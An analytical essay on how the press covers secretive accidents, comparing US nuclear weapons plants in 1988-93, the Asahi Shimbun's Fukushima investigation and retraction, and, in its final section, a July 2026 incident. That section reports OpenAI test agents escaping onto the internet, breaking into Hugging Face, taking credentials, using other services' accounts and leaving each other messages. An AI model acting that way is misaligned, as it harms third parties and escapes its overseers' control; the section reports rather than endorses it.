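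A secrecy law's effect on reporting about accidents would depend mostly on how Congress defined the secret. A law limited to model weights and working methods of attack would leave reporters free to write that a model had broken into a company's computers and that the developer had waited weeks to warn anyone. A law that copied the Atomic Energy Act and applied to "all data concerning" dangerous AI systems could cover both facts. Banning their publication would probably be unconstitutional, because they describe a past event and give an attacker little help, but a reporter might need years in court to establish that. Even the narrow law could discourage sources, who would have to judge which parts of an accident were secret and could lose their jobs or go to prison for guessing wrong.

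## American nuclear weapons plants become national news, 1988 to 1993

The American government kept accidents at its nuclear weapons plants out of the national news without an injunction like the one it sought in 1979 to stop a magazine from describing the hydrogen bomb. Local newspapers had been reporting dangers at the plants for more than ten years by October 1988, when The New York Times ran 20 front-page stories about them. Lanouette (1994), in *Reporting on Risk*, argues that the dangers were old news and that the story spread because it had become one about national security and the federal budget. His study is the main evidence that national-security framing can increase press scrutiny as well as suppress it.

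### Old news from twelve states

The weapons complex had 18 facilities in 12 states. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and Savannah River, in South Carolina, made radioactive materials for warheads. Rocky Flats, in Colorado, shaped plutonium into bomb parts, and Fernald, in Ohio, processed uranium. The Energy Department owned the plants and private contractors ran them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversaw civilian reactors, had no authority over the weapons plants, so the department did its own safety inspections.

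Reporters had plenty of material on safety problems at Savannah River in 1986. That July an environmental group published a study of 14,000 accidents, spills and equipment failures there, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Nuclear Tank Facility Called Public Danger* (1986). In November the Charlotte Observer used a Freedom of Information request to show that plutonium had built up past safety limits four times, according to *The Nation* (1986), a column of short news items in the Los Angeles Times. A year later a National Research Council committee criticised a backlog of about 200 unexplained reactor incidents, according to Physics Today's *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage*.

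Lanouette gives several reasons why national editors passed over this. The costs were hidden in the Energy Department's budget, and military secrecy concealed the procedures. The people who saw the dangers lived in remote places and depended on the plants for their living. Each plant looked like a local problem, and few people had described them as one failing system.

### Hanford and the newspaper in Spokane

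Hanford made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, and during the war editors had orders not to ask questions about the site. Macuglia (2013), who read hundreds of newspaper articles about Hanford, found that local reporting after the war was livelier than its reputation suggests. In the 1960s and 1970s The Seattle Times covered leaks, injured workers and radioactivity in wildlife. Newspapers also reported that 530,000 gallons of radioactive and toxic liquid had leaked between 1958 and 1973. Macuglia describes the result as a middle ground between knowing and not knowing. Residents could tell that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell how serious it was because the measurements were classified.

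Karen Dorn Steele, a reporter at The Spokesman-Review in Spokane, sought those measurements. She began looking into Hanford after the Reagan administration restarted an old plutonium factory there in 1983. The next year a worker risked her security clearance to phone Steele and warn of a possible explosion. Steele followed up and found documents confirming that the FBI had audited 40 kilograms of missing plutonium. In *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford's nuclear mission*, Steele says that officials in the towns beside the plant called the newspaper anti-Hanford and even unpatriotic. The accusation must have been easier for the newspaper to withstand because Spokane is about 150 miles away and needed Hanford's jobs much less than those towns did. A month after the story, Hanford gave the press its first tour of the factory.

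In 1985 farmers across the river from Hanford told Steele about lambs born mummified in the early 1960s. They also said that men in white protective suits had walked their fields with Geiger counters and never shared their findings. One couple kept a "death map" of their neighbours' cancers and early heart attacks. Hanford's top radiation safety officer told Steele that the department had done no off-site studies and would not expect to see anything.

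Steele and others then demanded the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and in early 1986 the department released 19,000 pages. The newspaper used them to work out that Hanford had emitted nearly a million curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1957, compared with 15 to 24 curies from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Steele also revealed the Green Run, an experiment in December 1949 in which the Air Force had a Hanford plant turn off its filters. The Air Force wanted to practise tracking the kind of radioactive cloud it expected from Soviet factories.

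This was full scrutiny, since Steele used the government's own measurements to refute its assurances. It drew a reaction in the region, including a classified briefing for the Northwest's members of Congress. But the three national television networks' evening news programs together carried only four reports about the whole weapons complex in 1986 and 1987. All four were about a Hanford reactor's resemblance to the one at Chernobyl or its shutdown for repairs, not about the iodine.

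### A bad restart and a list of accidents

Savannah River's P-reactor had been out of service for four months when its operators began to restart it on 7 August 1988. An engineer at Du Pont, the chemical company that ran the plant, had calculated where the control rods would be when the chain reaction began. His calculation was badly wrong, partly because he had not allowed for the decay of tritium into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons. The operators noticed the discrepancy but continued the restart. Two days later the reactor could no longer sustain its power, and they shut it down. The Department of Energy approved a second start the same day, and on 10 August the power rose slightly before an operator corrected it. The reactor shut down again on 17 August.

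*Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River, S.C* is Peach's (1988) testimony about these events for the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress. He concluded that workers and the public had been in no danger, but that nobody in the control room had understood what was happening. Staff told inspectors that they would do the same again. The chairman of the Department of Energy's outside safety committee had learned of the problem from a newspaper reporter, a week after the department knew.

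National papers reported the closure in August, but it did not become a big story. On 30 September two congressional committees held a joint hearing, and the chairmen, Senator John Glenn and Representative Mike Synar, released a 1985 memo by a Du Pont supervisor. It ranked the 30 "incidents of greatest significance" at the plant's five reactors since 1957. In 1960 the power of one reactor rose ten times faster than was considered safe. In 1970 operators tried three more times to start a reactor that had shut itself down, and melted some of its fuel. That same year 900 workers spent three months cleaning up after another part melted. Technicians had made that accident worse by ignoring a radiation alarm for two hours. The Times's front-page article of 1 October, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1988), gave these examples.

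The Times could make more of the memo than other papers because it was already preparing a four-part series on the weapons plants. The memo contained new information, and the hearing made it timely. The Energy Department then helped prolong the coverage by changing its account. On the day of the hearing it said it had not known about the accidents, but within four days it acknowledged that Du Pont had reported them to the department and its predecessor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). As with the hidden video at Monju, reporters could now ask who had known and kept quiet.

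Forrest Remick, vice-chairman of a committee that advised Savannah River on reactor safety, thought the press had been unfair. In *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River* (1988), he compared the power rise in August to a car's cruise control drifting from 50 to 51 miles an hour. He also denied that the memo was secret or the work of a whistle-blower. He said plant staff had drawn up the list because his committee recommended it, and had discussed it with the committee in 1986. Remick was right that the August event was harmless, and his account of the memo is believable. But it also means that his committee had known about the 30 incidents for two years before the public did.

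### Lanouette's counts

Lanouette counted how much the main national newspapers and television networks reported on the weapons complex:

| Outlet | Period | Reports | On the front page |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | October to December 1988 | More than 85 | 39 |
| Los Angeles Times | October to December 1988 | 46 | 7 |
| Washington Post | October to December 1988 | 21 | 7 |
| Wall Street Journal | October to December 1988 | 21 | 7 |
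| Network evening news (ABC, CBS, NBC) | 1986 and 1987 | 4 | |
| | January to September 1988 | 0 | |
| | October 1988 | 23 | |
| | November 1988 | 3 | |
| | December 1988 | 10 | |

Lanouette writes that by late October the Times was running a "crusade", something rare in modern journalism. Many of its articles recycled pieces from years before. The three big news magazines had published one article on the subject between them in the first nine months of 1988. They ran ten by the end of the year, and none of them mentioned that the scandal was an old story.

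Lanouette slightly exaggerates the New York Times's lead. He writes that no other national paper carried its own story until 6 October, but on 4 October a senator placed a Wall Street Journal article about the hearing in the Congressional Record. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant* also appeared the day after the hearing, but its wording is so close to the New York Times's that it was probably the same article, syndicated. There is no count of newspaper articles from before October, so the table shows the jump only for television.

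Network coverage collapsed in November, after the presidential election, and partly recovered in December, when there were new cracks in a Savannah River reactor and the department and the White House were in dispute over money.

### The tritium shortage

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, boosts the explosive power of nuclear weapons. It decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so the government had to keep replenishing the supply in its roughly 22,000 warheads. In 1988 Savannah River was the country's only source of tritium, and all three of its operable reactors were shut down. On 9 October the Times reported on its front page that one official considered keeping them closed "tantamount to unilateral nuclear disarmament". By the following week the subject had come up in a presidential debate.

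Lanouette thinks the possible decay of the nuclear arsenal turned a collection of safety problems into a national story, because it concerned everyone and not just people living near a leak in South Carolina. The budget also drew national attention. Since the spring, the department had been warning Congress that modernising the complex would cost far more than expected, in an election year when the parties were fighting over the deficit. According to Physics Today, the General Accounting Office put the cost of modernising and cleaning up all the plants at at least $100 billion.

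Energy Secretary John Herrington had good reason to welcome the attention. He wanted two new reactors, at a cost of $6.8 billion, and publicity about the old ones' problems strengthened his case. Lanouette calls the shortage a "press agent's dream" for Herrington, who went on national television to explain it, and writes that he admitted using the disclosures to get more money. In an October headline listed in the Congressional Record, the Times also attributed the department's "rare openness" to finances, along with the fear of a serious accident.

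In 1988 appeals to national security favoured disclosure, because officials said the danger was the shutdown, and publicity about leaking, badly run reactors supported their case. They still kept details of the arsenal secret, refusing to say when the tritium would run low. One told a reporter that "the Russians don't need to know" how often warheads needed refilling.

The framing also changed the subject of the story. Senator James McClure, who had put the newspaper articles in the Congressional Record, criticised complacency at the plant but said he did not wish to "belabor these problems". He used most of his speech to argue for two new reactors at two sites. In December the department announced that national security required it to restart one reactor before finishing the long-term safety improvements, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Lanouette points out that the plants were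 no more dangerous in October than before, and perhaps less so with the reactors off, but a reader worried about the tritium supply might well have wanted them running again.

Reporters tested the claim of a shortage. The Los Angeles Times' *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs*, published on 18 October, quoted unnamed officials at the Defense and Energy departments who expected no crisis that year or the next. Thomas Cochran, a scientist at an environmental group, explained that the government normally let a warhead lose 20 to 25 percent of its tritium before refilling it. Half a refill would therefore last at least two years, he said, so using half refills could stretch a nine-month reserve to 18 months or more.

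Other evidence against an emergency soon appeared. In December a Senate aide who worked on military matters called the emergency "overblown" (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Dept. Preparing to Restart 3 Savannah River Reactors in 1989*). Early in 1989 the department's head of defence programmes told senators that tritium supplies would last at least until the end of the year (Los Angeles Times, *Official Calls Tritium Supply Stretchable*). The New York Times, which had done the most to publicise the shortage, then found that the government was still selling tritium to companies (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989).

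Whether Herrington got the money he wanted is less clear. The White House refused to add any for repairs that year, and in December the department was trying to raise $200 million by what amounted to borrowing against future budgets. In 1990 the next administration still planned to restart all three reactors and build two more. By March 1993 the Cold War was over and the government was mothballing the last reactor, according to The Washington Post's *Savannah River Reactor to Stay Shut* (1993).

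But the department's secrecy did weaken. In June 1989, facing a criminal investigation at Rocky Flats, it promised to end more than 30 years of silence about its weapons plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vows to Lift 30-Year Veil of Secrecy at Weapons Plants* (1989). Most of the press coverage must have appeared too late to influence the other big reform, an independent board to oversee the plants' safety. An Energy Department official told The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour on 11 October that the president had already signed the bill creating it.

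### Eighteen patients with code names

Lanouette's second case concerns 18 people injected with plutonium between 1945 and 1947 by doctors working for the atomic weapons programme, without the patients' full knowledge or consent. This case was also on the public record. A government press release described the injections in 1976 and named the cities where the hospitals were. In 1986 a congressional report gave details of these and many other radiation experiments. Both documents identified the patients only by codes.

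Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the Albuquerque Tribune, came across the experiments in the spring of 1987 while reading old documents at an air force base. Her editor said it sounded interesting but he had hired her to cover neighbourhoods, according to *The Plutonium Files*, an article in The Nation. She spent her spare time tracking down retired scientists and filing requests for records. It took her five years to identify the first patient, "CAL-3", as Elmer Allen, a railway porter from Texas. Allen had died the year before without learning what the doctors had done. The paper, which had a circulation of 35,000, then let her work on the story full time and paid for lawyers to press her requests.

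The Tribune published her series in mid-November 1993, naming six patients and printing their pictures. The national media ignored it for three weeks, although the New York Times had just run a front-page article about human "guinea pigs" in Soviet nuclear tests. At a press conference on 7 December, Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, acknowledged government wrongdoing and promised to compensate victims. She also disclosed 204 secret nuclear tests and the size of the country's plutonium stockpile. The next day, the Times and the Post mentioned the experiments only as one disclosure among several. The Times gave the patients' story its own front-page article on 17 December.

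O'Leary said openly that she wanted to win back public trust in her department. Her motive was more attractive than Herrington's, but she too publicised her predecessors' failures for her own purpose. She did not have to argue that the country was in danger. With the Soviet Union gone, she could release figures about the arsenal that an energy secretary in 1988 would probably have refused to discuss.

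### How far two cases go

Lanouette concludes that risks become national news only when a broader national issue gives them meaning. That is plausible, but national security was that issue in only one of his two cases. He attributes the 1993 coverage to the victims' names and O'Leary's promise. In both cases, the energy secretary had something to gain from the story.

The order of events in 1988 also raises doubts about how much the tritium shortage explains. By 6 October, three days before it published the article on disarmament, the Times was running two front-page articles in a day, and by Lanouette's own account two other national papers joined in on 7 October. The security argument may have spread the story further, especially to television, but it did not start it. An ABC documentary had made that argument in 1987, warning that an accident at Savannah River could cripple the country's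 only source of nuclear weapons material, but the networks' evening news did not mention the plant until October 1988.

Many other things could have made October's coverage different, and Lanouette's monthly totals cannot separate their effects. Rocky Flats closed a building on 8 October after three people received doses of radiation, and a few days later Ohio's governor was demanding that Fernald close for good. Physics Today traces the scrutiny to Chernobyl, after which Herrington ordered safety reviews of the American plants. Remick blamed politicians who wanted publicity before an election, which would help to explain why the networks nearly dropped the subject in November even though all the tritium reactors were still shut. The indexing hypothesis predicts that critical coverage will grow when officials contradict one another in public, as they were doing then. One of the department's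 safety chiefs had compared the attitude of some of its senior managers to NASA's before the Challenger disaster.

His explanation of 1993 has a similar weakness, because names and faces were not enough to draw national attention. Steele published her farmers' names and stories in 1985, but they did not become national figures. Welsome's patients had names and faces too, and the national press did not cover them until a cabinet member spoke.

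Lanouette also chose two stories that became national news, so he cannot say how often officials announced something shocking and editors ignored it. He worked for the General Accounting Office, whose investigations feature in both stories, although he wrote in a personal capacity. *Tritium and the Times* (Lanouette, 1990), an earlier study, follows coverage of the plants from 1980, but it concerns the same story. All this evidence comes from one author writing about one department. It shows that national-security framing can help a story gain coverage, since the Times's tritium article and the television coverage that followed are hard to explain otherwise, but it cannot show that this is common.

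The role of the two energy secretaries is better documented, but only partly encouraging for reporters. Herrington and O'Leary spoke up when their department needed money or trust, which had little to do with when the public was most at risk. Hanford's largest iodine releases were in the 1940s and 1950s, when no official had anything to gain by mentioning them. Welsome and Steele spent years getting documents out of the government. They could do so because the law entitled them to request the documents and, eventually, their editors were willing to pay for lawyers.

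## Fukushima and the Asahi newspaper's investigative unit, 2011 to 2014

The Asahi Shimbun, Japan's second-largest daily, put far more into its investigation of the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant than Eileen Welsome's small New Mexico newspaper put into hers. In October 2011 it set up a unit of 30 journalists, whose work on the accident won the country's top newspaper award two years running. In September 2014 the paper retracted the unit's biggest story. It then punished the people responsible and barred the remaining members from writing about Fukushima, although the police had arrested nobody and no court had ordered the paper to act.

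In *The Asahi Shimbun's Foiled Foray into Watchdog Journalism*, Fackler (2016) blames this outcome more on Japan's journalism than on its government. He ran the New York Times's Tokyo bureau from 2009 to 2015, so he knew the people involved but had also competed with them.

### Press clubs

Japanese ministries and agencies have press clubs, groups of journalists who work inside the building and usually come only from the major newspapers and broadcasters. Fackler argues that the clubs discourage the close scrutiny of officials they are supposed to provide, because a member who writes too critically, or about a subject officials have not approved, can lose access to briefings and leaks and so miss stories that all the rival papers have, which can ruin a career.

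In the first weeks after the accident, the big newspapers mostly repeated the government's assurances that everything was under control. The government was understating the accident and concealing that reactors had melted down. It also failed to give evacuees its forecasts of where the radiation would spread. Fackler and a colleague published the first full account of that failure in an American newspaper in August 2011. The press clubs can't fully explain why the big newspapers repeated the government's assurances, since even an independent reporter would have struggled to find out what was happening inside the reactors. But the public blamed the press for failing to challenge the official account, and the Asahi created its unit to win back readers' trust.

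### Thirty reporters and a daily series

The Asahi formed a team of about ten investigative reporters in 2006. The paper's circulation was falling, and the editor who set up the team thought independent investigations were the only way for a newspaper to survive the internet. After Fukushima, the paper tripled the number of journalists on the team and gave them their own section. The section's head, Takaaki Yorimitsu, had come from a regional newspaper. He taped a "No More Pooches" declaration to the newsroom door, meaning that his reporters would not be the press clubs' pets.

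The unit's series, *The Promethean Trap*, ran daily from October 2011. It revealed a gag order on scientists after the accident and examined the government's failure to give evacuees information about radiation. The series won the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association's prize in 2012. The unit won again in 2013 for showing that contractors were cutting corners in the multibillion-dollar radiation clean-up. Yorimitsu told Fackler that his reporters used the facts they gathered to build accounts that challenged the authorities' versions.

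Other outlets were publishing less about Fukushima, particularly after Shinzo Abe's pro-nuclear government took office in December 2012, so the Asahi stood out more and more. Makoto Watanabe, a member of the unit, recalled hearing that the prime minister's office wanted the unit's stories stopped. Some of the paper's other journalists also disliked the unit because it wrote about subjects they considered theirs, and those in the press clubs complained that it was angering officials and endangering their own access.

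### The plant manager's testimony

Masao Yoshida, who managed Fukushima Daiichi during the accident, spoke to a government inquiry for more than 28 hours and died of cancer in July 2013. According to the Cabinet Office's letter to witnesses, the inquiry had promised them that it was not seeking to assign blame and would not release their interviews if they objected. Yoshida objected in writing. But The Asahi Shimbun's *The Fukushima Nuclear Accident as Told by Plant Manager Masao Yoshida* (2014) reports that at his first interview an investigator warned him that his words might be made public almost unedited, and he replied, "That is OK."

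Two of the unit's reporters, Hideaki Kimura and Tomomi Miyazaki, obtained the transcript, which was more than 400 pages long. On 20 May 2014 the Asahi reported on its front page that on 15 March 2011 about 650 workers, 90 percent of those at the plant, had violated Yoshida's order to stay and withdrawn to Fukushima Daini, another nuclear plant ten kilometres away. It also accused TEPCO, which runs both plants, of hiding this for more than three years.

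TEPCO's *Partial Evacuation of Staff from Fukushima Daiichi* (2011) had already said that about 650 people moved to a safe place and about 70 stayed. The news was that Yoshida had wanted those who left to stay nearby. Staff at another TEPCO plant had followed his video conference that morning and taken minute-by-minute notes of what people said, which the lawyer Yuichi Kaido reproduces in *On the Opinion of the Asahi's Press and Human Rights Committee* (2014). At 6.32, after a loud noise and a pressure reading of zero at reactor 2, TEPCO's president told everyone but a minimum crew to leave. At 6.42 Yoshida told staff to shelter in a part of the site with low radiation and return once headquarters had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

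Most of them went to Daini anyway. At about 8.30 TEPCO told reporters in Tokyo that workers had moved temporarily to safe places at the same plant, and did not mention Daini. At nine o'clock, instruments near the main gate recorded 11,930 microsieverts an hour, the highest reading of the accident.

Yoshida told the inquiry that he had not said to go to Daini. He thought he had told people to wait near the plant, but somebody had relayed the message wrongly and told the drivers to go to Daini. He compared it to a game of telephone. He also said that, on reflection, Daini had been a much better choice, because the workers would otherwise have spent hours outside in full face masks. The Asahi's printed article left out both remarks, although its English website carried them.

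The testimony therefore supports the claim that most of the staff did something other than what Yoshida had intended, but not that they knowingly disobeyed him. The English translation was more misleading, because its headline said that workers "defied orders" and "fled". The New York Times' *Fukushima Workers Fled Plant After Accident Despite Orders* (2014) described hundreds of "panicked employees" abandoning the plant. Some foreign media compared the workers to the captain of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry, who had abandoned his passengers a month earlier.

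### Three disputed words

The Asahi's Press and Human Rights Committee, a standing panel of three outsiders, reported on 12 November 2014. It found "grave mistakes" in the article, according to The Japan Times (2014), and approved the retraction. The reporters had already defended their wording, as Watanabe (2020), in *The journalists fell silent*, explains:

| Word | Reporters' defence | Objection |
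|---|---|---|
| Order | Yoshida was in charge of an emergency comparable to a war | The instruction was vague, and he did not make sure that it reached people |
| Violation | A driver who misses a traffic sign still breaks the law | The paper had not interviewed anyone who heard the instruction |
| Withdrawal | From ten kilometres away, nobody could return quickly | Yoshida and 68 others stayed and ran the emergency response |

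The defence of "violation" is the weakest, because drivers can see a traffic sign, whereas Yoshida spoke over a video link when people were already leaving. The defence of "order" is much better, because Yoshida gave all his instructions over that link and the panel itself accepted that he had given this one.

Kaido, who belonged to a group of lawyers suing for the release of the inquiry's records, argues that the panel was wrong and the Asahi right. His main new evidence is a series of faxes from the plant to the nuclear regulator. In the first, a reference to moving the emergency headquarters to Daini is crossed out. The second describes a temporary evacuation. In a third, apparently sent at 7.25, the plant reports that the headquarters is moving to Daini after all. Kaido takes this as proof that a real withdrawal took place. But the faxes went out in Yoshida's name, which suggests that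 his staff were not defying him. Kaido acknowledges that the exact times of the faxes are uncertain.

In a commentary inside the paper, Hideaki Kimura asked who would control a damaged reactor if the power company's employees left, and whether it would have to be the fire service, the army or the Americans. That question is valid whether or not anybody disobeyed. Nobody took readings from reactor 2 for four hours that morning. When a fire broke out at reactor 4, a subcontractor's crew that had gone to Daini refused to return because it was not safe. The government inquiry said the workers who left returned the same day, while Watanabe says more than 80 percent were still absent the next day.

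The Asahi could have made the same point without accusing anyone, and some of its editors had suggested how. Seto (2016), in *The substance of the Asahi Shimbun report withdrawals*, describes the objections. On 18 May science and politics reporters asked whether "violation" was the right word. The next day editors in Osaka considered a headline saying that the manager's instruction had not got through, which would have been accurate. Late that night proofreaders in Tokyo warned that the headline seemed to blame the workers. The deputy editor in charge had answered the early objections by saying that other documents supported the story. He had read only extracts from the transcript and, to protect the source, had refused to show it to senior editors, so only the two reporters had studied it closely.

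### From the scoop to the retraction

Criticism began at once but remained manageable for nearly three months. On 21 May TEPCO's president told a parliamentary committee that Yoshida had meant staff to go to Daini only if nowhere on the site was safe enough. Ryusho Kadota, who had interviewed Yoshida for a book, called the story a distortion, and two weekly magazines repeated his criticism. The Asahi demanded corrections and apologies from the magazines. In July the Kyodo news agency published detailed interviews with people who had been at the plant, none of whom had known of an order to stay.

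The Asahi then created a much bigger problem for itself. On 5 August it retracted 16 old articles about the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War. The articles had relied on a man who claimed to have rounded up women in Korea by force, and the paper now concluded that he had lied. *“Comfort women” coverage and a conservative administration* (Watanabe, 2020) reports that the Asahi did not apologise because its president, Tadakazu Kimura, feared that an apology would make readers doubt its other reporting on the subject. Late that month the paper refused to run a column by Akira Ikegami, a popular journalist, who had written that it should apologise. It published the column in September, after magazines had found out about the refusal.

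Rival newspapers now had their own copies of Yoshida's testimony. On 18 August the Sankei used it to attack the Asahi's story, and the Yomiuri did the same on 30 August and the Mainichi on 31 August. Many people suspected that the prime minister's office had leaked the testimony to discredit the Asahi, but nobody has proved this. The Yomiuri also put brochures in the letterboxes of Asahi subscribers, accusing their paper of tarnishing Japan's honour over the comfort women.

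On 1 September the head of the unit told his reporters that the Asahi would not give in, and the paper had drafted a long rebuttal. The next day senior editors from other departments gave their opinions of the story, most of them harsh. They objected that the reporters had not interviewed people who were there and that the wording went beyond the facts. The paper set up a new team, which excluded the reporters, to decide what to do. On 6 September a crisis manager warned the president that he might lose his job over the two controversies together. Four days later, senior editors concluded that the story's main claim was wrong and that correcting a few words would not be enough.

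The Asahi's president announced the retraction on 11 September, the day the government published the testimony. In the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2014), Yoshihide Suga said that newspapers had been printing fragments of the testimony, as Yoshida had feared, so keeping the rest secret would now go against Yoshida's wishes. The Asahi's scoop had therefore helped to make the whole document public, and the Japan Federation of Newspaper Workers' Unions gave the retracted story a special award for this in January 2015.

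ALPA Japan (2014), a group of pilots' unions, warned that breaking the promise of confidentiality would make witnesses speak less frankly to future accident inquiries. Suga had dismissed the same worry when a reporter raised it.

### What happened to the unit

The Asahi disciplined the two reporters on 28 November, according to the Japan Subculture Research Center (2015), and both later left. The president resigned. Yorimitsu, who had already handed over the unit to a successor, moved to a Saturday supplement, where he wrote about entertainment. The paper kept the unit but cut its staff, and the unit's output fell sharply. The ban on writing about Fukushima did the most damage to scrutiny of the accident, because it also applied to reporters who had not worked on the retracted article and who knew the subject better than almost anyone else in Japanese journalism.

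In January 2015 the paper promised to expand its investigations and hire a public editor to look into readers' complaints, according to iMediaEthics' *Japan newspaper Asahi Shimbun hiring Public Editor after 3 Scandals, Law Suits*. Watanabe left in March 2016 because he felt the paper was preventing him from doing investigative work.

The attacks did not help the Yomiuri, whose average circulation in the second half of 2014 was about 605,000 lower than a year earlier. The Asahi's fell by about 442,000 over the same period.

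### Who stopped the reporting?

Fackler gives three main reasons for the retreat. Newspapers depended too heavily on access to officials, journalists at different companies had little loyalty to one another, and colleagues at the Asahi turned against the unit. The evidence for this lack of loyalty among journalists is public and very strong. Ryuichi Kitano, an Asahi reporter, told Fackler that the government hardly needed to criticise the paper because other media did.

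The evidence about access is weaker because it comes largely from members and former members of the unit, most of them anonymous, who had reason to resent their colleagues. Their stories are specific, though. Watanabe, for example, remembered a press-club reporter asking him after lunch not to tell anyone that they had met.

Fackler is least convincing about the internal revolt, which he attributes mainly to resentment and to journalists defending their status as insiders. Some may well have had those motives, but the editors consulted on 2 September were right about the article's faults, and colleagues had made very similar objections before publication, when there was no crisis to escape.

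These faults explain why the paper had to correct the story, but not why it retracted it in full. Seto thinks that correcting the headline and apologising would probably have been enough. He suspects that the president retracted the story to draw attention away from his own decisions, including the refusal to run Ikegami's column. *Pulling Ikegami's column was the biggest problem* (Watanabe, 2020) gives this some support. It describes a staff meeting in October 2014 where four of the six executives present said that dropping the column had been the most serious mistake, and none could explain why the paper was punishing people only for the Fukushima story. But senior editors had also favoured a full retraction, so the president's motives cannot be the only reason.

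The government did put pressure on the Asahi, but mostly indirectly. The paper's managers worried that parliament would summon their president over the comfort women articles. Abe attacked the paper in parliament over those articles, but only on 3 October, after the retraction. The Asahi had withstood much worse, including the murder of one of its reporters by an ultranationalist in 1987. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Sinking a bold foray into watchdog journalism in Japan* (2016), the political scientist Koichi Nakano argues that the retreat still helped Abe, because other media saw they could be next and "gagged themselves".

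Most likely, the unit's mistake gave its opponents a chance to attack, and the unrelated scandal left the paper too weak to defend the rest of the story. The unit might have survived if the headline had been more careful or the scandal had not happened.

### The Specially Designated Secrets Act

The Specially Designated Secrets Act lets the Japanese government classify information about defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism. Officials who leak such secrets face up to ten years in prison, and people who incite them to do so face up to five. Parliament passed the law in December 2013, but it played no direct part in the case because it took effect a year later, three months after the Asahi's retraction. Yoshida's testimony had been confidential because of a promise to a witness, not because the government had classified it.

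There is no known case of the authorities using the law against reporting on the accident. Two years after the law took effect, Fackler wrote that Abe's government had neither arrested Asahi journalists nor taken them to court to make them reveal their sources. The law may still have discouraged people from talking to reporters.

Reporters Without Borders, a Paris-based group that ranks countries by press freedom, says that the secrets law has encouraged self-censorship. Fackler reports that Japan fell from 11th in the group's ranking in 2010 to 72nd in 2016, although *Japan Languishes at 62nd in Press Freedom Ranking* (2026) puts it at 12th in 2010. Japan was 62nd of 180 countries in 2026, four places higher than the year before. But its score had fallen, according to State Media Monitor, and it rose only because other countries did worse. The ranking combines many factors, including politics,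 laws and journalists' safety, so it cannot show how much the Asahi's retreat or the secrets law contributed to Japan's fall.

### Tansa

Watanabe and Hideaki Kimura helped launch Tansa, a nonprofit investigative newsroom. In 2019 it began publishing Watanabe's series on the retraction, including his eyewitness account of the staff meeting. Watanabe also wrote in the series that nobody had yet investigated whether less radiation would have escaped if the 650 workers had stayed on the morning of 15 March 2011.

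## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing internally got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models and datasets. Reporters covering the accident were better placed than the Asahi's rivals had been after its Fukushima scoop, because Hugging Face had its own records and published first. The Asahi's scoop depended on one leaked transcript, which its rivals could not read for three months.

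OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI models with ExploitGym, a set of nearly 900 tasks. It ran the models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to see how much the models could do. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of these agents attacked Hugging Face and took some of its internal data, passwords and access keys. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets.

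### Five disclosures in six weeks

| Date (2026) | Disclosure | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown AI agent system | Its own detection of the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models did it | Hugging Face's announcement, then an alert on OpenAI's own network |
| 28 July | OpenAI says its agents also used accounts on four other services | Demands from AI executives, reporters' questions and Hugging Face's detailed post-mortem |
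| 5 August | OpenAI staff tell a security conference that agents had been leaving each other messages since May | Leaks to Reuters, and questions to OpenAI's chief executive at the Capitol |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside groups publish theirs | OpenAI's promises in July to publish its findings |

The order of events does not prove that one caused the next. OpenAI had its own reasons to publish, and several kinds of pressure often came in the same week.

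### The victim's announcement

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an AI system had run from start to finish, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know whose model it was and had informed the police. It also complained that commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from a hacker. On 20 July, before the public knew that OpenAI was involved, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) treated the attack as one of the first of its kind.

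OpenAI did not know either until that day. According to its later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the thief had taken any of its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its own network, which seemed unrelated. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and said that the address of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison called this exchange his favourite detail of the affair.

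OpenAI's alert started the search that led to its models, and Hugging Face's evidence confirmed the match. By then OpenAI had little reason to expect to stay anonymous, since Hugging Face had a server address and a police report. OpenAI might have come forward anyway. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that only a day before this admission, the company had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

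OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the two companies had "partnered" to address a security incident, and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the August report shows that the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

Because Hugging Face had published first, reporters could compare its account with OpenAI's. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* did so immediately and found that the companies gave different descriptions of how the agents got in. It also noted that OpenAI had not said what data its agents had taken or how long they had been inside. The two descriptions later turned out to cover different parts of the same attack, but a reporter with only OpenAI's announcement would not have known it was incomplete.

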